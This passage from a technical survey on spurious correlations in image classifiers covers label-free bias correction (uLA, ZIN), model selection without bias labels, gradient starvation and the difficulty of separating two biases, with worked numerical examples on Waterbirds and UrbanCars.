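where $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's score, or *logit*, for class $y$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Setting $\eta=0$ gives standard training. After training, the user drops the added term and classifies new images by $h_\theta$ alone.

Suppose the probe follows the background on every training image in Waterbirds. The table is then:

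| Probe prediction | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "waterbird" (water) | 1,057 | 184 | 85.2% |
| "landbird" (land) | 56 | 3,498 | 1.6% |

Let $\eta=1$, and let the new network start with equal scores for both classes, so that the adjusted probabilities equal the shares in the table. Each image pushes the scores towards its own label with a strength of 1 minus that label's probability. The waterbirds on water push towards associating water with waterbirds, with a total strength of $1{,}057\times0.148=157$. The landbirds on water push the other way, with a total strength of $184\times0.852=157$. On land, both totals are 55.

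The gradient for the background is therefore zero. The contributions towards using the bird's appearance all have the same sign and add up to 424. In standard training from the same starting point, each image contributes 0.5 in magnitude, and the totals are about 2,160 for the background and 2,400 for the bird.

The adjustment also changes how large a score difference the network must later produce. To give a waterbird on land an adjusted probability of 90%, the network's own score for "waterbird" has to exceed its score for "landbird" by 6.3. For a waterbird on water, a difference of 0.45 is enough.

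The cancellation is exact only because the proxy in this example is perfect. A real probe also gets some images wrong because they are difficult, which is the same problem that makes error sets noisy. Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that, with true bias labels and a flexible enough network, the method maximizes a lower bound on the average accuracy over groups, but the proof doesn't cover using the proxy in place of those labels. Their search selected strengths of $\eta=3$ on Waterbirds and $\eta=1.5$ on CelebA, so the network did better with a stronger adjustment than the example suggests.

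### Scoring a model without bias labels

The same probe provides a validation score. With $K$ classes, there are $K^2$ combinations of true label and probe prediction. If $S_{y,b}$ is the set of validation images with label $y$ and prediction $b$, the score of a network $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b}\mathrm{accuracy}(f;\,S_{y,b}).$$

For tasks with few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average. The proxy has only as many values as there are classes, so the score can't balance several biases separately.

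Take 1,000 validation images in two equal classes, with 95% bias-aligned. Network A always follows the background, and network B is right on 90% of every group:

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Score, if the reference model follows the background | 50% | 90% |
| Score, if the reference model is nearly always right | 95% | 90% |

Ordinary accuracy picks the wrong network, and the score corrects this if the reference model's predictions follow the background. In the last row, the reference model classifies 98% of the images correctly on either background, and its few mistakes have little to do with the background. Network A is therefore right on about 95% of the images in every combination, and the score again picks the wrong network.

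A reference model trained end to end can come close to the last row because it may fit the whole training set. That would also spoil the adjustment, because if the reference model got every training label right, the adjusted probability of the correct label would be 1 from the start and the final network would have nothing left to learn.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples, running the same search for settings with each kind of reference model. The validation score's correlation with the true group-balanced test accuracy was 0.819 with the linear probe and 0.690 with the network trained end to end. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.721 to 0.885 and 0.588 to 0.770), so the probe's advantage is plausible but not firmly established. The end-to-end network's score presumably remained useful because a network that has fitted its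 training set still relies partly on the bias for new images.

The search also varies how long the reference model is trained, and the published algorithm scores each run with that run's own reference model. An overly accurate reference model can raise a biased network's score, as in the table, so the search could end up favouring a biased network. Fixing a single reference model before comparing runs would avoid this.

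### How much of the improvement comes from the settings

Tsirigotis and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies for uLA and several alternatives. MaskTune hides part of each image in a second round of training. Logit correction, an earlier method related to uLA, trains its biased network alongside the final one.

| Method | Bias labels for choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
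| Standard training | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Standard training | yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| MaskTune | no | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | no | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Logit correction | yes | 90.5% | 88.1% |

uLA improves greatly on standard training without using any bias labels for training or settings. But on Waterbirds, standard training does just as well if someone uses bias labels to choose its settings. Most of the improvement there may therefore come from a better choice of settings, although the two rows for standard training come from different papers and may differ in other ways. On CelebA, uLA is still about nine points ahead, so the adjustment probably contributes something of its own. The average accuracy of uLA was 91.5% on Waterbirds and 93.9% on CelebA, compared with 97.3% and 95.6% for standard training.

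Many methods described as label-free still use bias labels at this stage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares a range of methods and keeps the version of each network with the best worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without bias labels. This treats the methods equally, but a user without bias labels couldn't choose a version this way.

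*NeuronTune* (2025) distinguishes semi-supervised methods, which need some bias labels on held-out data to perform at their best, from unsupervised methods, which need none. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure are semi-supervised by this standard, because their worst-group accuracy falls sharply without those labels.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Reweighting needs at least a few examples of every group. To see what happens without them, Tsirigotis and colleagues used photographs of a robot arm holding an object in one of six shapes and six colours. The label is the shape. In the training data, each shape appears in only some of the colours, while the test data contains all 36 combinations equally often:

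| Colours per shape in training | Share of test images with a familiar combination | Standard training | Group DRO | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

Standard training and Group DRO score about as well as a classifier that recognizes shapes only in familiar colours. Group DRO can't help because the missing groups have no examples to upweight. For the same reason, bias labels on the validation set don't help with choosing settings.

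uLA does much better, but mainly because of its self-supervised starting point. When Tsirigotis and colleagues replaced the proxy with true colour labels, accuracy rose considerably further. They conclude that the probe did not extract the colour well here and that the improvement over the other methods came from the self-supervised training.

### Small datasets in the 2026 reproducibility study

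Delzer and Bender tested correction methods under conditions closer to those in medicine. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. Four of the five methods they compared need group labels: Group DRO, retraining the last layer on a balanced set, removing the bias direction from the embeddings, and penalizing the network's sensitivity to that direction. They did not test uLA, *Just Train Twice* or Learning from Failure.

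They ran each of these four methods twice, once with true group labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which makes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. The technique worked almost perfectly when the bias was the brightness of a plain background. When the bias was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. When the bias was gender, it produced no usable groups.

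Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand, knowing which bias they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the result. Some clusters reflected other patterns, such as a black bar across some tissue images. These may have been real biases too, but there were no labels to test this.

Correcting a model with poor group labels can make it worse. On images of ovarian follicles, where size is the bias, the average accuracy over groups was 72.5% before correction. The sensitivity penalty raised it to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from the heatmaps. On the plain-background dataset, the same method did better with the heatmap labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), probably because of chance in the choice of settings.

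With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one lucky prediction raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points. If a biased network has a 40% chance of getting each of the four bias-conflicting images right, it gets them all right about 2.6% of the time. In a search over 100 settings, two or three would then look perfect on those groups by luck (if their results were independent). Delzer and Bender found mismatches between validation and test results. In one experiment with gender as the bias, removing the direction at the first layer gave the best validation result, but removing it at the sixth gave the best test result. uLA's validation score would have the same problem on so few images.

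Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistent method, needed no group labels. It generates altered versions of an image that change the classifier's decision, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy over groups on six of nine datasets. However, a network trained on unbiased data replaced the expert, because a person would have had to judge four altered versions of each of 1,000 images. On one set of tissue images, the method made no difference (75.4% before and after), and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

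### Two explanations for the same data

More validation images would make the choice of settings more reliable, but they wouldn't show which feature is the bias. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrate this with two features. Scaled to 10,000 images, their example concerns handwritten digits with two possible labels, collected in two batches of 5,000. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Two different processes could have produced them:

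- Someone labelled the images by shape and got 25% wrong. Colour then happened to agree with the label in 80% of the first batch and 90% of the second.
- Someone labelled the images by colour and got 15% wrong. Shape then happened to agree with the label in 80% of the first batch and 70% of the second.

The counts for the two batches, first plus second, are:

| Shape | Colour | All images | If shape is the core feature | If colour is the core feature |
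|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 6,375 | 3,000 + 3,375 | 3,400 + 2,975 |
| agrees | conflicts | 1,125 | 750 + 375 | 600 + 525 |
| conflicts | agrees | 2,125 | 1,000 + 1,125 | 850 + 1,275 |
| conflicts | conflicts | 375 | 250 + 125 | 150 + 225 |

The totals are identical, so no algorithm that sees only the images and labels can tell the two cases apart, however many images it has. Lin and colleagues prove that any training distribution with a spurious feature allows such an alternative explanation.

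They also trained classifiers on both versions and tested them on images in which the bias agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The methods included invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is given the batches, or environments, and tries to learn features for which the same prediction rule is best in all of them.

| Method | Knows the batches | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
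|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Nam and colleagues | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Creager and colleagues | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Creager and colleagues' method discards colour when colour is the core feature, just as it discarded shape in their own tests when few labels were flipped.

### Information that can settle the question

Knowing the batches resolves the example, because the core feature's agreement with the label is the same in both. Users often don't have such a division, but they may know when or where someone took each image. Lin and colleagues use this additional information, $Z$, to learn a division into $K$ environments. Their method, ZIN, solves

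$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{k}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{k}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ extracts features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is one fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the average loss over all examples, $R_k$ is the part from environment $k$, and $\rho$ assigns examples to environments using only $Z$. The bracket is positive if a separate classifier would do better than the shared one, which means the features relate differently to the label in that environment.

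In the digit example with shape as the core feature, a classifier that uses shape has a loss of 0.562 and no penalty. One that uses colour has a loss of 0.423 and a penalty of 0.010, because colour is slightly more reliable in one batch than in the other. The shape classifier therefore has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is above about 14. If colour agreed with the label in 70% of one batch and 100% of the other, the average would still be 85%, but the penalty would be 0.117 and $\lambda=1.2$ would be enough.

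Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN needs two conditions. First, $Z$ must add no information about the label once the core feature is known. Second, for every bias, some division based on $Z$ must change how the bias relates to the label. An error set breaks the first condition, because whether an example is an error depends on its label. A division that may depend on the label can make any feature look unstable, including the core feature.

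On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the bias, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN also reached 47.6% with one additional attribute as $Z$, but 67.3% with seven, including youth and eyeglasses. IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels. The seven attributes are human annotations too, so this test doesn't show that ZIN would do as well with information that doesn't need annotation, such as the date of a photograph.

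Another approach is to assume more about the features. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. They then require that the same feature, either the core feature or the bias, be the better predictor in every environment, and write that this resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. But colour is the better predictor in both batches whichever feature is core, so this requirement alone can't show which feature is core in the digit example. Their method also uses an assistant model meant to follow the bias, and someone has to justify the choice of that model.

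### When the answer exists but is hard to find

Even knowing the environments may not be enough in practice. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct datasets with known environments in which the core feature is a single direction in the input. An exhaustive search can find this direction from a moderate number of examples. An efficient algorithm that could find it from the same number would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard. The result depends on that assumption and applies to specially constructed worst cases.

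They illustrated the gap with artificial data in which 4 of 20 features were core. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method, but it had only 4,845 sets of four features to try. With 512 features, the size of a small network's embedding, there would be about 2.8 billion sets.

Their more practical result concerns how much the environments differ. In a simplified linear model with $d$ input dimensions, $k$ of them core, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

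$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the bias changes between them. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. If $\gamma$ is zero, no amount of data is enough. A hospital that wants to rule out scanner marks would therefore learn more from one very different scanner than from several similar ones.

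On artificial data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that the method found from 20% to 100%. The tests on photographs are less informative. On Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues compared a strong shared bias with no shared bias, and even standard training improved from 68% to 84% on the worst group. The weaker correlation could explain this improvement without any effect of diversity.

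### What a person still has to decide

Someone has to specify which feature the model should use. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that methods that use fewer bias labels still need them for validation, to specify which biases to address. uLA instead assumes that whatever a linear probe learns most easily is the bias. If the core feature is the easier one, as in the colour version of the digit example, the adjustment works against it. Looking at the images that the probe gets wrong is an easy way to catch this mistake.

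Users of ZIN have to judge whether their additional information meets its conditions. The date of a photograph probably does, but a diagnosis code written after the doctor saw the X-ray does not, because it contains information about the label. Chen and colleagues note that these conditions can't be verified without further assumptions.

Labelling a few examples can replace much of this guesswork. *NeuronTune* describes an earlier proposal to label only a small set of examples, chosen by their disagreement with an early-stopped network. In a validation set with 95% bias-aligned images, 100 random images contain about five bias-conflicting ones, while the images that a good probe gets wrong contain many more. It also helps to label some random images, since the probe will miss biases it did not learn.

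### Evidence beyond image classifiers

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested uLA only on images, and Delzer and Bender tested their five methods only on two-class image tasks with one network architecture. The work on environments also covers other kinds of data. Lin and colleagues predicted house prices, training on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and testing on newer ones. With the year of construction as $Z$, the mean squared error was 0.334, against 0.476 with standard training. They also classified land cover from satellite measurements over time. On locations in Africa, which the training data excluded, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 66.1% with latitude and longitude as $Z$. It rose only to 62.5% with climate data as $Z$, probably because climate helps to predict land cover and so breaks the first condition. Chen and colleagues report improvements of up to 30% on graph datasets, including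 some from drug discovery.

For text, the closest equivalents are the tests of *Just Train Twice* on sentence pairs and of Creager and colleagues' method on toxic comments, both of which involve a fixed set of classes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues worked with language models that write free text, but they knew which behaviour to measure when they checked the correction. uLA would need changes to work on free text, since its table requires a fixed list of classes. It would be easier to apply to a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer, because a user could tabulate the true preference against a probe's prediction. If the probe mostly predicted that people prefer the longer answer, the pairs in which they preferred the shorter one would correspond to the waterbirds on land.

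## Why two biases come out as one

The procedure described so far looks for a single bias. When a classifier relies on two, most label-free methods return either the stronger one or a mixture of both. This can happen because the methods record too little about each example, or because the data don't contain the information needed to tell the biases apart.

### The claim and the evidence for it

Dwivedi and colleagues claim that label-free methods based on training dynamics can't separate several biases. In support, they cite Jain and colleagues, who fit directions of failure, and uLA, but neither matches the description well. Jain and colleagues use the held-out errors of a finished classifier, so their method doesn't depend on training dynamics, and uLA produces proxy labels rather than a direction.

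The experiments of Dwivedi and colleagues don't test the claim either. Their accuracy tables compare their method with standard training and up to five other correction methods, but not with either of the two works they cite. The results do show that two biases can greatly reduce accuracy. In one dataset, FB-CMNIST, each handwritten digit has a usual colour and a usual background colour. With a bias ratio of 95% in the training images, standard training reached 57.9% accuracy on unbiased test images, and their method reached 91.5%. This comparison doesn't show what a label-free method would have found.

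*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly claims that methods that infer the missing bias labels adapt only to an individual bias. The works it cites partly support this. Jain and colleagues write that a class may have several important failure modes and that their method identifies only the most prominent one. Tsirigotis and colleagues define their problem with a single bias attribute. But these statements describe what the methods were designed for and don't explain what would go wrong with two biases.

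### One classifier with two biases

Take 10,000 images of cars, with biases in the same proportions as in UrbanCars. The label $y$ is $+1$ for an urban car and $-1$ for a country car. The input has three coordinates:

- the car itself, with the value $0.5\,y$
- the background, with the value $2a$, where $a$ is $+1$ for an urban scene and $-1$ for a country one
- the object beside the car, with the value $1.5\,b$, where $b$ is $+1$ for an urban object and $-1$ for a country one.

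The car always matches the label. The background and the object each match it in 95% of the images, independently of each other within each class. The background is the dominant bias only because its magnitude is larger.

The first update of a linear classifier is again proportional to magnitude times correlation for each feature:

$$w_1\;\propto\;(0.5,\;\;2\times0.9,\;\;1.5\times0.9)=(0.5,\;1.8,\;1.35).$$

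This vector has a cosine of 0.78 with the background axis, 0.59 with the object axis and 0.22 with the car axis, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. So the first gradient is a mixture of both biases and a little of the core feature.

With a step size of 2, the weights equal these three numbers. The car then contributes 0.25 to the margin, the background adds or subtracts 3.6, and the object adds or subtracts 2.025:

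| Background | Object | Images | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 9,025 | +5.88 | 0.003 |
| agrees | conflicts | 475 | +1.83 | 0.15 |
| conflicts | agrees | 475 | −1.33 | 1.56 |
| conflicts | conflicts | 25 | −5.38 | 5.38 |

The classifier gets exactly the 500 images wrong whose background conflicts with the label. The object conflicts with the label in 25 of them, or 5%, the same rate as in the whole dataset. Someone browsing the errors would therefore have no reason to suspect the object, even though it has three quarters as much weight as the background.

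The classifier's gradient therefore mixes the two biases, while its errors at the same point in training show only one of them.

The mixture is also hard to interpret. If a user ranks the images along $w_1$, the lowest 25 are those in which both biases conflict, such as an urban car on a forest road next to a cow. The user can't tell from these whether the road, the cow or the combination is the problem. Removing the mixed direction from the inputs would not remove either bias. For example, a linear rule with weights $(-3.6,\,1,\,0)$ is perpendicular to $w_1$, so the removal doesn't affect it. Its output is $2a-1.8y$, which always has the same sign as $a$, so the background can still be read from every image.

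The error set also changes as training continues. With small training steps, numerical integration shows that the same 500 images stay wrong until about time 13 (step size times number of steps). By then, the background's contribution has almost stopped growing and the object's has nearly caught up, because the two are equally reliable. The object and the car together therefore outweigh the background in images where only the background conflicts. For several hundred more units of time, the only errors are the 25 images in which both biases conflict. Whether a user would blame the background or see a rare combination of conflicts therefore depends on when they stop training.

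### Equally strong, correlated and identical biases

Now let the background and the object both have a magnitude of 2, so that each adds or subtracts 3.6. If only one of them conflicts, they cancel, and the car makes the prediction correct by a margin of 0.25. The error set after the first step is therefore the 25 images in which both conflict. This set excludes the 950 images in which only one bias conflicts, and the two biases are indistinguishable within it.

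This outcome requires the two biases to be nearly equal in strength at the first step. If the background's magnitude is 2, the object's must be between about 1.93 and 2.07. Below that range, the error set consists of the background conflicts, and above it, the object conflicts. An object with 95% of the background's magnitude would therefore not show up in the first error set.

Correlation between the biases causes a different mistake. Suppose the magnitudes are again 2 and 1.5, but half of the images with a conflicting background also have a conflicting object. Then 250 images have only a background conflict, 250 have only an object conflict, and 250 have both. The first gradient is unchanged, because it depends only on how often each bias agrees with the label. The error set still consists of the 500 background conflicts, but the object now conflicts in half of them, compared with 5% of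 all images. The object conflict therefore looks like a cause of the errors, although a classifier that ignored the object would make the same 500 errors.

In the extreme case, the two biases always coincide, so every urban background comes with an urban object. The classifier's output then depends only on their joint contribution. The weights $(0.5,\,1.8,\,1.35)$ and $(0.5,\,2.81,\,0)$ give the same output on every image, although a classifier with the second set ignores the object. No method that uses only such images and the classifier's predictions can tell these two classifiers apart, however many images it has. Telling them apart requires testing them on new or edited images, for example with the object cut out. This resembles the earlier result that we can't tell from the training data alone which feature is the bias, except that here both features are biases and we want to know which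 one the classifier uses.

### Several biases in the theorem on early training

In an appendix, Fazla and Hashemi extend their condition for when a network learns the bias first to any number of biases. Each bias $m$ has a strength $\beta_m$ and agrees with the label in a share $\alpha_m$ of the examples. The margin of an example initially falls, and its loss rises, exactly when

$$\sum_{m\ \text{conflicts}}\beta_m(2\alpha_m-1)\;>\;\beta_c+\sum_{m\ \text{agrees}}\beta_m(2\alpha_m-1).$$

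On each example, the conflicting biases have to outweigh the core feature and all the biases that agree.

The strengths in this formula are squared magnitudes, so the car has 0.25, the background 4 and the object 2.25. Multiplying the two biases by 0.9 gives 3.6 for the background and 2.025 for the object. If only the background conflicts, the loss rises because $3.6>0.25+2.025$. If only the object conflicts, the loss falls because $2.025<0.25+3.6$.

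A strong bias can hide another that would have been easy to find on its own. The object would easily meet the condition for a single bias, since $2.025>0.25$. If the background were uninformative, all 500 images in which the object conflicts would initially get worse and would form the error set. With an informative background, the 475 images in which only the object conflicts improve from the start.

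With more biases of similar strength, the model's prediction follows the majority of them. Suppose three independent biases are equally strong, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time, and all are stronger than the core feature. The model then misclassifies an example if at least two of the biases conflict with the label, which happens in about 73 of 10,000 examples. Each bias conflicts with the label in about two thirds of these errors, so the error set doesn't isolate any one of them.

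The proof uses only each bias's own agreement with the label, so the condition also holds when the biases are correlated. The direction in which an example's loss first moves therefore can't show whether they are correlated. The extension also assumes that the network processes each bias with separate parameters. In a real network, the same neurons may respond to both the background and the object, and learning one would then change, from the start, how the network responds to the other.

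Fazla and Hashemi's algorithm is simpler than this theory. It trains one biased model, records each example's loss over time, and clusters the examples into two groups. With two biases, an example can agree or conflict with each, which gives four combinations, so at least one group must contain more than one of them.

### How much each output can hold

An error set records only whether the prediction for each image was right or wrong. With two biases, the user wants to know whether the background conflicts and whether the object does. Each has a 5% chance of conflicting, so finding out whether one does provides 0.286 bits of information on average, and finding out both provides 0.573 bits. When the background is stronger, the error set provides 0.286 bits, all about the background. When the two are equally strong, it provides only 0.025 bits, because it separates just 25 images from the other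 9,975.

The loss gives more information than the error set. In the table for the main example, each of the four groups has a different loss. Ranking the images by loss would put the 25 double conflicts first, then the 475 background conflicts, then the 475 object conflicts. Dividing the images only into right and wrong loses the distinction between object conflicts and images with no conflict. But some real cars are harder to recognize than others, and that variation could easily hide the difference between losses of 0.15 and 0.003. If the biases were equally strong, ranking by loss would also fail to separate the two groups with a single conflict, because their losses would be the same.

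A proxy label has one value per class. With two classes it has two values, but two biases form four combinations. With ten digits, ten usual colours and ten usual background colours, it has ten values for 100 combinations. In the main example, the sign of the classifier's output equals the value of the background on every image. If uLA's probe made the same predictions, its proxy would label the background perfectly and contain no further information about the object within each class.

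This also undermines uLA's validation score, which balances accuracy over the combinations of true label and proxy label. A network that always followed the object would score 95%, because the object agrees with the label on 95% of the images in each combination, whatever the background. A network that was right on 90% of the images in every true group would score only 90%, so the user would wrongly choose the first. That network would get only 50% on test images with all combinations of label, background and object equally common.

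The limit comes from the proxy, not the adjustment. The formula that Tsirigotis and colleagues use for known bias labels would also work if the label had four values, one for each combination of background and object. Their probe can't supply such a label because it predicts only the class.

Fitting a flat boundary between right and wrong predictions gives one perpendicular vector per class. When the background bias is stronger than the object bias, the boundary separates the two backgrounds, and the vector lies along the background axis. The object doesn't affect the fit because it is distributed the same way among errors and correct predictions. When the biases are equally strong, the model is wrong only on images where both the background and the object conflict with the class. The best boundary separates those images from the rest, and its vector lies halfway between the two axes, with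 a cosine of 0.71 to each.

Each class has its own vector, so a classifier could in principle show a background bias among urban cars and an object bias among country cars. Having separate vectors would help only if different biases caused the errors in the two classes. Within one class, a single vector can't represent two directions separately. If the vector is a mixture of two directions, many different pairs could have produced it.

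With a linear last layer and two classes, the gradient with respect to the embedding also gives only one direction, because it lies along the same line for every image. Averaging over more images, or selecting only the errors, doesn't add a second direction. Gradients with respect to the weights differ from image to image because they contain the input, but their average is still one vector.

This table summarizes what each output would contain after the first step:

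| Output | Background stronger (2 and 1.5) | Equally strong (2 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Error set | 500 images, all the background conflicts | 25 images, all double conflicts |
| Proxy label | Value of the background | Majority vote of car, background and object |
| Boundary through the errors | Background axis | Halfway between the two axes |
| First gradient | Cosine of 0.78 with background, 0.59 with object | Cosine of 0.69 with each |

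### Gradient starvation

Even an output with more capacity would have to detect a second bias that the network learns more slowly because of the first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning others that are equally informative but rarer. Once a network uses one feature to classify an example correctly, the example's gradient shrinks, which weakens the signal for learning every other feature in that example.

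In the car example, the average gradient for the object falls to 19% of its starting value once the classifier uses the background as well as it can. This is the same factor, $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, by which a bias slows learning of the core feature. As a result, the object takes about 3 units of time to add 1 to the margin of an image it agrees with, compared with about 1.5 without the background bias. The gradient for the core feature, the car, falls further, to about 10.5% of its starting value, once the classifier uses both biases as well as it can.

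*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. It treats a wide network as linear in its parameters and splits what the network can learn into perpendicular directions, which it calls features. Each has a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2:

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0 .$$

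The paper proves that this happens with the cross-entropy loss when two features are coupled and the first is stronger. Features are coupled when the same examples contain both, so fitting an example with one leaves less to learn from the other. Starvation would not occur if every example contained only one feature. The proof assumes weak coupling and a penalty on large weights, but coupling is strong here because nearly every car image contains both biases. The theorem therefore supports the mechanism but does not predict the size of its effect in this case.

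Its definition of a feature helps explain why the biases come out together. For a linear classifier, the features are the singular vectors of a table in which each row is an input multiplied by its label, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. In the car example, the strongest is roughly $(0.19,\,0.80,\,0.57)$, a mixture of background and object that accounts for 91% of the table's total squared size. The next is roughly $(0.06,\,-0.59,\,0.81)$, which is mostly the difference between the object and the background, and accounts for 8%. Both biases follow the label and so usually agree, which makes what they have in common much stronger than what distinguishes them. A user who wants to separate them needs the second direction, which starvation would suppress.

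How long starvation lasts depends on whether the first feature learned ever predicts the wrong label. *Gradient Starvation* describes an experiment on points in a plane, where the two classes curve around each other. The network used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. After the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes by a small margin, the network used only the horizontal position. Training for longer did not change this, and neither did dropout, batch normalization or a different optimizer. In the car example, the background predicts the wrong label on 5% of the images. Those images keep producing large gradients, so the classifier eventually learns the object. If the background had always matched the label, the signal for the object would have kept shrinking towards zero.

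The paper's remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

$$\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2 .$$

Each image now has an ideal margin beyond which the loss rises again. The background can't give all the images that margin, because it pushes the conflicting ones in the wrong direction. In the car example, the only rule that reaches the ideal margin on every image uses the car alone. Real core features are imperfect, so the result would be less clean. Spectral decoupling could therefore produce a less biased classifier, but it doesn't identify the biases. It also has no effect on the first step, since the penalty has no gradient when all the outputs are zero.

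### Two biases in photographs

Zhao and colleagues studied how two biases combine in photographs. They trained image classifiers on versions of ImageNet-9, which has nine broad object classes. One version contained only the objects, and others added the natural background, a watermark, or both. The watermarks varied in font, size and position. They tested the classifiers on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

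Classifiers trained with backgrounds did worst, and those trained with watermarks did better, so the background was the stronger bias. When both were present in training, accuracy was between the two single-bias results. Adding another watermark had a similar result. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the classifier relies less on the background when it can also use the watermark. They assume that performance with several biases often lies between the results for each bias alone.

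The car example behaves similarly later in training. After time 13, the classifier gets an image right if only the background conflicts, because the object compensates. A classifier with no object to rely on would still get that image wrong. Someone who measured only how much accuracy falls when the background changes would conclude that the background bias was mild and might not look for a second one.

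In the car example, the images on which both biases conflict have much lower margins than any others, so the result does not show that several biases are always less harmful than the strongest one. A test set that varies only one feature would not include these images.

### Limits of the methods and limits of the data

Dwivedi and colleagues are right about the outputs of the two works they cite, because a proxy with one value per class can't represent two independent biases and one vector can't represent two directions. Their claim is too broad when applied to training dynamics, since a single training step gives all four groups different losses in the car example. It is also too broad for label-free methods in general, since the methods of Vitry and colleagues and of Păduraru and colleagues both return several vectors per class without bias labels. Experiments would have to show whether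 those vectors correspond to separate biases, and most of the tests described so far involved one planted bias.

Calling the result the "dominant" bias can also be misleading. The first gradient contains both biases, and an error set from later in training may contain only the images on which both conflict with the label, so neither identifies the dominant bias. A user who gives such a result a single name, such as "country background", may overlook the other bias.

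These limits don't apply to methods that record more, for example by keeping the losses, using a proxy with more values, or fitting several vectors. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest finding unknown biases by clustering directions like those of Jain and colleagues, then suppressing those biases with their own correction method. On FB-CMNIST, their method got 91.5% of the unbiased test images right when it had labels for both biases, so the training data contained enough informative images to correct for both.

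Whatever the method records, the evidence for telling two biases apart comes from images in which one bias agrees with the label and the other does not. If each bias agrees with the label in 95% of 10,000 images, and the two are independent within each class, there are 950 such images. If half of the images that conflict with one bias also conflict with the other, there are 500. If 98% do, there are only 20, ten for each bias. With ten images, an observed error rate of 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even a fairly large difference between the biases could be due to chance. If there are no such images, someone has to collect or create them.

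Real attributes can come close to this extreme. On CelebA, with lipstick and heavy makeup as the biases, Dwivedi and colleagues measured how far a model's predictions exaggerate the association between gender and these attributes. Their correction lowered the score only from 0.37 to 0.35, although it used labels for both biases. On a set of photographs in which gender was associated with sports or kitchen objects, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.10. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that gender remains partly entangled with makeup after the correction. Even so, accuracy on the CelebA images that conflict with the makeup bias rose from 84.7% to 92.0%.

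A user who suspects two particular biases can check for this problem before choosing a method by labelling both attributes in 300 random images. If the biases are as independent as in UrbanCars, the attributes should disagree in about 28 of those images. If they disagree in one or none, collecting images in which they differ would probably help more than a better algorithm.

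## What happens when only the strongest bias is removed

The background is the stronger of the two biases in UrbanCars. In experiments, a new classifier trained not to rely on it usually becomes more accurate on images in which only the background conflicts with the label, as expected. But it often becomes less accurate on images in which only the object conflicts. Li and colleagues named this the *Whac-A-Mole effect*, after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

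### The UrbanCars experiments

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure this effect. The training images have the two 95% correlations described earlier. The 500 test images cover the eight combinations of car, background and object evenly, with about 62 images for each.

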